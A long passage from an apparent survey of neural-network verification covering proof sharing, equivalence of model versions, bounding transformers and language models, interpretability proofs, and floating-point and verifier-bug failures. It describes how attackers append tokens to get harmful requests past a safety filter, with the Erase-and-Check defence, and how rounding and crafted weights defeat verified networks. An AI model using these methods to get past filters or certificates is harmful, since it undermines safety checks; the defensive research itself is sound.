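This takes three bounds instead of five. MUC-G4, a tool for compressed networks, applies a similar idea to solvers for logical constraints. It extracts a minimal set of constraints that rules out a violation in the original network and uses it to guide the search in the compressed one.

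Proof transfer reuses results from the middle of a network. The verifier proves that every point in a box of activations at some layer leads to an acceptable output, then stores the box as a template. If the activations for a new problem fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In the two-neuron network, the box in which both activations lie between 0 and 2 guarantees an output of at most 4. The new version's activations lie in [0, 1.9] and [0, 2], which fit inside the box, and its output layer has not changed, so the same guarantee holds. If the later layers had changed, the verifier would first have to recheck the template on the new network.

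Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) examined when templates save time in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, published in August. If a share ρ of the problems match a template at layer k of L, and the layers all take equally long, then

speedup = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L)

The overhead is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of normal verification time. With seven layers, a template at layer 3, a match rate of 80% and an overhead of 5%, the speedup is 1.69. If nothing matches, the speedup is 0.95, so templates make verification slower.

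Templates stop matching when different problems make different neurons unstable. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of 20 problems leaves ten of them unstable. One template with ten unstable neurons can cover all the problems if the ten are always the same, but if they are always different, the template needs 200, and the bounds after it will probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of neurons that stay stable across most of the problems. If the share is low, templates will probably fail. A high share does not guarantee success, because the ranges of the neurons' values may still not fit the template.

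They compared the existing method, which always puts one template at each of two fixed layers, with their own tool, FastCert. FastCert tries 200 sample problems for each image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates or decides to use none. Each cell gives the match rate, then the speed relative to verification without templates:

| Network | Fixed layers | FastCert |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained for certified robustness to patches | 87.0%, 1.91× | 98.6%, 2.10× |
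| Digits, ordinary training | 56.0%, 1.21× | 90.2%, 1.34× |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.5%, 0.91× | 88.7%, 1.17× |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0%, 0.92× | 10.2%, 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0%, 0.90× | 0.0%, 0.99× |

Sharing proofs at best halved the time in these experiments, so it would not be enough to verify a network if the verifier were far from succeeding. The experiments also used many problems about one network rather than the same problem about two versions. A template from one version would probably fail on another if the change in weights moved the activations outside the stored box, but the study did not test this.

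### A guarantee for most inputs

SimCert, another tool for compressed networks, certifies at a chosen level of confidence that the two versions behave similarly with high probability, whereas ReluDiff and VeryDiff cover every input in the region.

The weaker guarantee can be more informative when the stronger property is false. In the classifier above, with A's score fixed at 1.5, the two versions disagree on about 1.9% of the square of possible inputs. Top-1 equivalence therefore fails, but a counterexample proves only that the versions disagree on at least one input. A developer could learn roughly how much had changed from a certificate that the versions agree on at least 98% of inputs drawn evenly from the square, which would be true here.

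But such a guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way, and an attacker could choose inputs from the 1.9% every time. So it is useful for judging the effect on ordinary users, but not for security.

### Stating the property in a standard language

Until 2026, the standard language for verification problems, VNN-LIB, could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people had to merge them into one file first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the verifier can't share bounds between the two networks and that the merged file is not the one that will run in the product.

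Version 2.0 allows a problem to declare several networks. Leaving out the version line and the limits on the inputs, the two-neuron comparison looks like this:

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network new
  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (or (> (- W[0] Y[0]) 0.1)
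            (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.1)))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample: an input for which the two networks' outputs differ by more than 0.1. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.1. The line `isomorphic-to` declares that the networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, so the verifier can pair their neurons.

A similar line, `equal-to`, declares two copies of the same network. This is useful for proving monotonicity, the property that raising a certain input never lowers a certain output. The proof has to compare two runs of one network on different inputs, which is the kind of comparison DiffPoly was designed for.

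The 2026 verification competition included 50 equivalence problems and 50 monotonicity problems based on ACAS Xu, written only in the new version. They were in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that got too few votes for the regular track. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points on the extended track's six benchmarks, so no tool did better on the equivalence or monotonicity benchmark. The scores are relative, so they do not show how many of the problems it solved.

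PyRAT came third on the track, and its developers told Ladner and colleagues that its zonotopes for relations between networks had helped it handle the new properties. VeryDiff did not take part, so it is still unclear whether a specialised tool beats the best general one.

### Where the method stops working

Tracking differences works well only if the analysis can pair neurons that compute nearly the same value. Swapping the two neurons in the running example leaves its output unchanged for every input, but ReluDiff would then compare x1 + x2 with x1 − x2 and bound the output difference by [−4, 4], which is no better than using separate intervals. Two networks trained separately have no natural pairing. Adding neurons with zero weights can replace those removed by pruning, but it does not solve the pairing problem.

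The two versions' weights also have to be close. Teuber and colleagues warn that larger differences, and errors that build up over many ReLUs, can reduce the speedup. This makes the method better suited to compression or light retraining than to a major update. An update that corrects mistakes also shouldn't be equivalent to the old version. Ruling out only the negative flips would require knowing where the old version was right, which again requires labels or some other test oracle.

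The networks in these experiments are also small. The largest that ReluDiff and NeuroDiff analysed has 4,096 hidden neurons, while DeepPoly can now bound single networks with millions. Tracking differences takes more computation than analysing one network, because it requires bounds on both networks as well as on the difference.

Even a complete proof that two networks are equivalent does not show that either is correct. A new version of a model usually keeps most of the old version's mistakes because it starts from the old version's weights. If the old version misreads a stop sign throughout some region of inputs, a proof of top-1 equivalence there guarantees that the new version misreads it too.

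## Bounding the outputs of transformers and language models

The verifiers described so far work best on networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Current language models are transformers, which also multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and bounds on these operations are much looser. Singh and colleagues' Scepter can bound convolutional networks with millions of neurons, but most transformers that researchers have verified from input to output have six layers or fewer.

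### Why transformers are harder

Attention is the operation that lets each token in a transformer draw on the others. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, it takes the dot product of i's query and j's key, which gives a score. Softmax then turns i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

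weight on token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

The output for token i is the average of all the values, using these weights.

Every multiplication in a ReLU network involves a weight that is fixed after training, but attention multiplies queries by keys and softmax weights by values, and all of these change with the input.

Softmax also makes the tokens' weights depend on each other, because raising one score lowers every other token's weight. Suppose there are two tokens and both scores can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The weight on the first is 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), which ranges from 0.12 (s₁ = −1, s₂ = 1) to 0.88 (s₁ = 1, s₂ = −1), so either token could have the larger weight. If the analysis then bounds the two weights separately, it loses the constraint that they add up to 1. If the tokens' values are 10 and 11, the true output lies between 10.12 and 10.88, but separate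 bounds allow anything from 2.5 to 18.5.

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's hidden state and divides by the standard deviation. If the hidden state is (t, −t) with t between 1 and 2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is t, so the first number always becomes t/t = 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately, which gives [0.5, 2].

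Researchers often avoid this by changing the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the vision transformers in the 2026 competition use batch normalisation instead, which after training only multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds another. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 normalisation steps from a model the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. After further training, its loss on web text was only 0.0087 higher, at 3.2056. However, a proof about the altered model does not apply to the original.

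Errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer in any network, but a transformer layer contains several operations in a row that are difficult to bound.

### Tighter bounds on products

Suppose a query number q and a key number k both lie between −1 and 1. Because (1 + q)·(1 − k) and (1 − q)·(1 + k) are never negative, the product has two linear upper bounds:

q·k ≤ 1 + q − k
q·k ≤ 1 − q + k

The 2020 method of Shi and colleagues always uses the first of these bounds, which can be a poor choice. If q = x and k = −x, the product −x² is never above 0, but the first bound becomes 1 + 2x, which can reach 3. The second bound can also reach 3.

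Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two. Any mixture is also a valid bound:

q·k ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)·(q − k), for any α from 0 to 1

Here α = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 1. The smaller of the two original bounds equals the first bound minus the ReLU of (the first minus the second), so choosing α is equivalent to choosing the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below. Liu and colleagues use gradients to search for α, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLU slopes.

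They tested this on ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including the compact language model TinyBERT. For each method, they searched for the largest change to one word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) that the method could prove harmless. With one layer, the new bounds did about as well as the 2020 method. With six, the change proved harmless was up to 3.6 times as large. These models also leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise interpolates between earlier linear bounds, and also tries tangents to quadratic ones. It too finds that the advantage grows with depth, as one would expect if errors compound.

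*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which bounds a transformer's outputs using "multi-norm" zonotopes. These can limit a group of noise variables jointly instead of one by one, so they can describe regions such as a Euclidean ball, which ordinary zonotopes cannot represent exactly.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also allow products of noise variables. In the example, q = ε₁ and k = −ε₁, so their analysis stores the product as −ε₁² and gets the exact range, [−1, 0]. It also stores the constraint that the softmax weights add up to 1. Multiplying these products together quickly increases the number of terms, so the method has to merge the smaller ones, which loses precision.

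### Solving the softmax exactly

Once a verifier has a range for each score, it needs the lowest possible value of the average

(c₁·e^(s₁) + … + c_K·e^(s_K)) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

where cⱼ is a lower bound on what token j contributes to the final result. Earlier verifiers replaced softmax with a simpler function before they took the c's into account. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact minimum.

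Raising one token's score always pulls the average towards that token's c. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens. At the minimum, the tokens with the lowest c's have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by c, we only need to check the K + 1 places to split the sorted list. For 128 tokens, that is 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10³⁸.

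With three tokens, c's of 0, 1 and 3, and all scores between −1 and 1, the four candidates are:

| Tokens with a score of 1 (the rest have −1) | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Token 1 | 0.43 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.66 |
| All three | 1.33 |

The exact minimum is 0.43. Bounding each weight separately gives a lower bound of only 0.25, and adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1 raises it to 0.34. No sound method that uses only the c's and the score ranges can give a lower bound above 0.43. A method that also accounts for how the scores depend on each other might, because the scores may not all be able to reach their extremes on the same input.

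Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers that use attention, treating patches of the image as tokens. The table gives the share of correctly classified digits that each verifier proved robust:

| Task | Change allowed per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
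| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large for two digits, but at the same perturbation size the method proves almost no images robust when there are ten. A ten-digit proof needs nine comparisons to succeed instead of one, and 0 and 1 are unusually easy to tell apart. Some of the unproved images may also not be robust.

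On selected small attention models, the method beat branch and bound in two comparisons, proving 62.5% of cases versus 50.0% in the first and 50.0% versus 29.2% in the second. It took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch and bound took minutes. The improvement is smaller when the network contains more than attention. For a network with a complete transformer block that classified 70.8% of unaltered clothing images correctly, certified accuracy at a limit of 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%.

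Input length is a more serious obstacle for language models, which routinely read thousands of tokens. On artificial attention problems, the exact softmax bound proved 18.0% of the cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

Some other designs avoid this growth. Mamba, for example, reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory h by a rule of the form

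new h = a·h + u

where a lies between 0 and 1. If a is always 0.5 and each u is uncertain by at most 0.1, the uncertainty in h never exceeds 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, however long the text is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use this to certify small models for any number of repetitions of a passage, even if each repetition contains different changes. On one task, models with a simple rule of this kind kept over 80% accuracy when trained for such certificates, but two of three Mamba models fell below 78%. In a real Mamba model, a and u also depend on the input, and intervals lose much of their precision in computing them.

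### The largest language models with a proved property

How large a model researchers have verified depends on how much of it the proof has to cover. The main results from 2026 are:

| Model | Parameters | Property | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | A first-layer attention head gives the most weight to the same token | Proof |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | The predicted next token stays the same | Bounds with a sampled error estimate |
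| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | A second-layer attention head gives the most weight to the same token | Bounds with a sampled error estimate |
| Llama 3.2 1B | About 1 billion | An interpretable copy of one component stays close to its target | Proof, over a region built from samples |

The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε. For ε = 0.001, they proved that the attention heads in the first layer, which are attention operations that run side by side, kept their top token in 70.2% of cases. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 72.7%, so the proved figure was too low by at most 2.5 percentage points.

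Carrying the shapes through one layer at a time proved nothing for the second layer of GPT-2, so for deeper layers Zhang and colleagues approximate all the earlier layers together with a linear function around the actual input, then add a term for the approximation error. They have a formula that is guaranteed to bound this error, but their reported results use a tighter estimate, which they computed from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2.

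They describe all these results as sound, but sampling can miss the worst input, so the results for deeper layers and for the output are not proofs in the sense of the earlier sections. Attacks found no false certificate in 450 trials, which is reassuring but does not prove that none exist.

With that estimate, GPT-2 small kept its predicted next token in 45 of 50 cases when that token was compared with only the 20 most likely tokens, and in 20 of 50 when it was compared with the whole vocabulary. For GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of the second-layer cases, and attacks showed that at most 90.9% could be certified. Each input had only eight tokens and took about 45 minutes to process.

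The last row comes from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026). The paper also reports bounds for other models, including Gemma 2 2B, which has about twice as many parameters. But each proof covers only a single layer, so we can't infer anything from it about what the model will write.

### Proofs about explanations of a model

Several of these results test claims about a model's internals rather than its answers. Earlier work had labelled two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the same word. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For ε = 0.0005, they proved that head 0.10 kept its top token in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for head 0.1 in only one. First-layer bounds are tight enough on average that most of this difference between the heads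 is probably real, although a failed proof does not show that head 0.1 is unstable. At ε = 0.002, they could not prove it for either head on any sentence.

Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which resemble the crosscoders used in model diffing. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state from interpretable features, and a transcoder uses such features to imitate a layer's feedforward part, the network that follows attention. A safety auditor might read these features instead of the model's own activations, but this is useful only if the sparse autoencoder or transcoder copies the original accurately. Ladner and Althoff bound the difference between the copy and the original. This is the ε-equivalence described in the previous section, except that the copy is compared with one component of a model instead of with an old version of the model.

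In GPT-2's second layer, the autoencoder's error was typically below 1 for every number in the hidden state, but replacing words with synonyms changed the hidden state itself by similar amounts. The bounds were worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so imprecise analysis only partly explains the worse bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with a loss based on the bounds cut its proved error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 when words were replaced with synonyms.

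These proofs do not yet combine into a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region around hidden states they recorded from reworded sentences, but they did not prove that the region contains every hidden state the layer can receive. For the autoencoder in one middle layer of GPT-2, the region would have to be about five times as large to contain them all.

Somani's proofs concern a circuit, a small part of a model that performs one task. The task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani replaced two attention heads with explicit programs and adjusted only the weights attached to them. The finished circuit has three connections and uses only one of the two programs. Over 1,280 listed prompts, the proofs show that:

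- the circuit always picks the right mark,
- irrelevant changes to the text never alter its choice,
- every connection is necessary for some prompts, and
- changing each number in its final hidden state by up to 0.01 never alters its choice.

Somani acknowledges that simply running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts is enough to check its choices on them. The last property covers infinitely many hidden states, so no number of runs could settle it. Proving it still takes only a short calculation, because without a final normalisation step the scores are linear. If the right mark leads by m, its lead survives any change of up to

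m / Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

where u and v are the weights that lead to the two marks. For example, a lead of 0.3 and weight differences that add up to 20 give a limit of 0.015.

The result provides little information about the full model, which still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after Somani disabled both replaced heads. Other parts of the model can evidently do the same job. Somani had first tried to find exact circuits in the unmodified model. For closing brackets, one small circuit got 255 of 256 new prompts right, and the only circuit that made no mistakes used all 144 attention heads. The quotation circuit has no guarantee for prompts outside the list, and Somani reports one such prompt on which it fails.

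### A box around an embedding is not a set of sentences

Every point in a box around an image is a slightly altered image. Word embeddings, however, are separate points, and most of the space between them corresponds to no word. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ε values between 0.001 and 0.002 are only 3–7% of the ε needed to reach the nearest other token. Their regions therefore contain only one real sentence, the original. A proof over such a region shows that the computation is stable, but it does not cover any rewording of the sentence.

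*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model may need to try every input in the worst case. This is infeasible even for ten-token inputs, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences.

A common compromise is to build the region from synonyms. One region can then cover many sentences, since ten words with five options each give almost ten million combinations. Ladner and Althoff enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex shape, while Xie and Alanwar use a box around a word and up to eight of its neighbours. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness.

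But these shapes may contain unwanted points. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1, 1), "fine" at (3, 2), "great" at (2, 4) and "bad" at (1.5, 3.5). The smallest box around the three synonyms also contains "bad", so a sentiment classifier that works properly could not satisfy the property on that box. The triangle between the synonyms excludes "bad", but almost none of its points correspond to words.

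These regions also contain too little, because a region with a fixed number of tokens leaves out rewordings that add, drop or reorder words. The desired property may also be false. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Such a change is not always a mistake, because a different word can call for a different continuation.

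The safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, verifies only a small classifier that takes its input from a language model. The pretrained language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses that list to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks the classifier over a box meant to contain rewordings of a sentence. The approach follows *NLP verification* (Casadio and colleagues, 2025), which takes methods developed for images and adapts them to text.

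α,β-CROWN settled every instance because these classifiers are tiny. The proofs are complete for the classifier, but the embedding model is not guaranteed to place a new rewording inside the box. If it places "Am I speaking to a human?" outside, the proof does not apply to that sentence. A larger box covers more rewordings but is also more likely to include sentences with a different meaning.

### Guarantees for larger models

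GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. For models that large, researchers mostly offer other kinds of guarantees.

A statistical guarantee, like those for compressed models, only requires running the model, so it is practical for models of almost any size. For example, if a model handles 3,000 random prompts without a failure, its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The test uses real sentences, which avoids the problem with embeddings, but the guarantee does not cover prompts that an attacker chooses.

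Proofs can also cover a filter placed around the model. Erase-and-Check, which Kumar and colleagues presented in 2024, protects against attackers who add text to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the system runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end. One of these 21 texts must be the original request, so if the filter catches that request on its own, the system also catches the attack.

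This argument holds for a language model of any size, but its strength depends on the filter's accuracy, and it covers only this kind of attack. It also requires more computation when the attacker has more freedom. If five extra tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the system would have to check about 79 million versions.

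## Errors in verifiers and gaps in specifications

The proofs in the earlier sections do not account for three problems: computers round when they do a network's arithmetic, verifiers have bugs, and for most networks nobody can write down the property that matters most.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with real numbers, but networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, this format can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In this format, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 is 1.

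Suppose someone adds this constant to the output of the two-neuron network and then subtracts it:

y = (a1 + a2 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In real arithmetic this changes nothing. Let class A have a fixed score of 1.5 and class B the score y. For x1 between 0.55 and 0.65 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, both ReLUs are on and y = 2·x1 is at most 1.3, so a verifier can prove that the network always picks A. At x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0, both activations are 0.6, and the results are:

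| Calculation | y | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1.2 | A |
| 32-bit, adding a1 and a2 first | 2 | B |
| 32-bit, adding a1 and the constant first | 0 | A |

With the first 32-bit order, the network picks B throughout the region, although the proof is mathematically correct. The software library and the hardware usually determine the order, so moving the network to another machine can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves in general that bounds on the real-number output need not contain the deployed network's output, and reports that none of the verifiers tested was sound for deployed networks.

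Rounding can make even a single activation function lose a property. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

### Verified networks that misbehaved

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, as follows:

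1. Take an image that the verifier reports as robust, and darken it until the verifier can only just prove robustness.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the surrounding region that comes closest to changing the class.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying inside the region, until rounding tips the network into a different class.

The experiment used 64 images, half of them digits and half CIFAR-10 photographs, and five implementations of the same network. The method worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and 32 of those cases used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

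These failures occurred on images that Jia and Rinard had adjusted so that the verifier could only just prove them robust. An incomplete verifier gives some protection against such failures because its bounds are loose. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a certifier's loose bounds are enough to protect its guarantees from floating-point rounding. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the input moves by a distance ε, one class's lead over another changes by at most L·ε, so the predicted class stays the same if its lead over every other class is larger than that. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, and it computes with exact fractions, so neither bugs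 nor its own rounding should affect the result.

Murray still found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the normal sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around ordinary test images found none. When the networks ran on 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at sizes up to about 0.009. That is still well below normal, but the problem matters more as developers adopt shorter number formats.

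The outcome was different when an attacker controlled the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Using the same attack on a CIFAR-10 network, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for people verifying networks they trained themselves, but a serious one for anyone using a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network.

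### Allowing for rounding

The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example above, this gives [0, 2] for y, so the verifier no longer reports a proof that the network picks A. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding this way.

Outward rounding can still fail if the verifier and the network add numbers in different orders. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 by adding the small numbers first gets exactly 16,777,218, so there is nothing to round and its interval is a single point. A network that starts with the large number loses both 1s to rounding and outputs 16,777,216, which is outside that interval. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses an example of this kind to show that interval arithmetic is unsound when the order of addition is unknown.

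A wider allowance covers every order. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Here that comes to just over 2, enough to include 16,777,216. However, this formula assumes ordinary addition, and some fast convolution methods rearrange the calculation more thoroughly. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover.

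Murray adds a similar allowance to the Lipschitz check:

lead > L·ε + D

where D bounds the effect of rounding on every input within ε. This rejected all the false certificates, took milliseconds per image and cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. ERAN, an existing verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its allowance was so large.

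Proving robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary protects against rounding error only if someone has bounded that error. Quantisation can remove the error. For example, if the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result. The network must use only weights and activations that fit this scheme.

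Software verifiers already model floating-point numbers, so they could also be used to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. For now, they are less trustworthy than the specialised verifiers whose assumptions they would check.

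### Bugs in the verifier

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim of "proved" leaves nothing to run. In the 2026 verification competition, the organisers usually did not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as having given incorrect results or failed to supply a counterexample:

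| Tool | Incorrect result or missing counterexample | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The first column includes both false proofs and badly reported counterexamples, and the latter are much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

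A low error count is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, refines the samples with a search for extreme values, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and found only two errors of any kind, because they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

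Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. In the two-neuron network, y ≤ 2 is true for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, x1 = 1.00005, x2 = 0 would count as a counterexample because it gives y = 2.0001. The rules could therefore accept both one tool's proof of the property and another tool's counterexample to it.

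Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one software library. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the organisers no longer use its answer to penalise a tool that proved the property. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points.

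### Tests with known answers

Two of the competition's benchmarks are designed to expose false proofs. SAT ReLU, the set of networks built from logical formulas, has 50 instances with a counterexample and 50 without, and its designer knows which are which. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduced *SoundnessBench*, which hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier that claims to have proved an instance with a hidden counterexample must have a bug. The competition's version has 60 instances on two image-sized networks, so it tests verifiers' code for convolutions, which SAT ReLU does not. Ladner and colleagues say that future competitions may use such known answers in scoring.

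ACT includes a check that needs no known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the outputs lie within the computed bounds. If a verifier reported y ≤ 1.9 for the two-neuron network, running the network on x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would expose the error, because the output exceeds 1.9.

Once a test has exposed a bug in a verifier, the developer has to find its cause, which is hard when the network has thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) applies Zeller's delta debugging to verifiers. It takes a faulty verifier, a second verifier that serves as the oracle, and a problem on which the two give different results. It then repeatedly simplifies the network, keeping each simplification only if the results still differ.

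One simplification fixes each ReLU in a layer as on or off, according to its state at the known counterexample. In the two-neuron network, both ReLUs are on at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, so the network becomes y = 2·x1. The output at that input is still 2, so the counterexample remains valid. If the verifier still reports y ≤ 1.5 as proved, the developer can look for the bug using a network with no ReLUs.

Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on four verifiers that had given suspicious answers in the 2021 competition, and shrank the networks by 96.8% on average. DelBugV always needs a second verifier to detect a false proof, but it can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network.

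### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. For y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron network, the certificate could list the three cases from the branch-and-bound proof and say how to combine known inequalities in each:

| Case | Inequality to use | How to combine the input limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
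| h1 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0.5·h2 + 1 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region, that the ReLU line in the first row is valid, and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers, which takes most of the complicated code. A bug in that code can stop the verifier from finding a proof, but a correct checker will reject any invalid proof it produces.

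The storage and time needed to check a proof certificate depend mainly on the number of cases. At 1,000 bytes per case, the drone-controller proof with 1.1 billion cases would need over a terabyte of storage, and the checker would have to check every case. To avoid rounding errors, the checker also has to use exact fractions or careful outward rounding. Exact fractions are slow, and Murray calls them prohibitively slow at scale for one step of the Lipschitz method. The competition does not yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

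### Verifiers written by AI

Certificates would be especially useful for code that no person has fully understood. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code from a person's instructions. Vibecheck combines several known methods, including zonotopes and adjustable ReLU slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new.

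Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs and is not on the list of tools with incorrect results. Several tools with years of development behind them have worse records, so there is no reason to think that AI-written verifiers are less reliable in practice. But Vibecheck's record has the same weakness as SobolBox's low error count, because it shows only that no other tool refuted any of those proofs.

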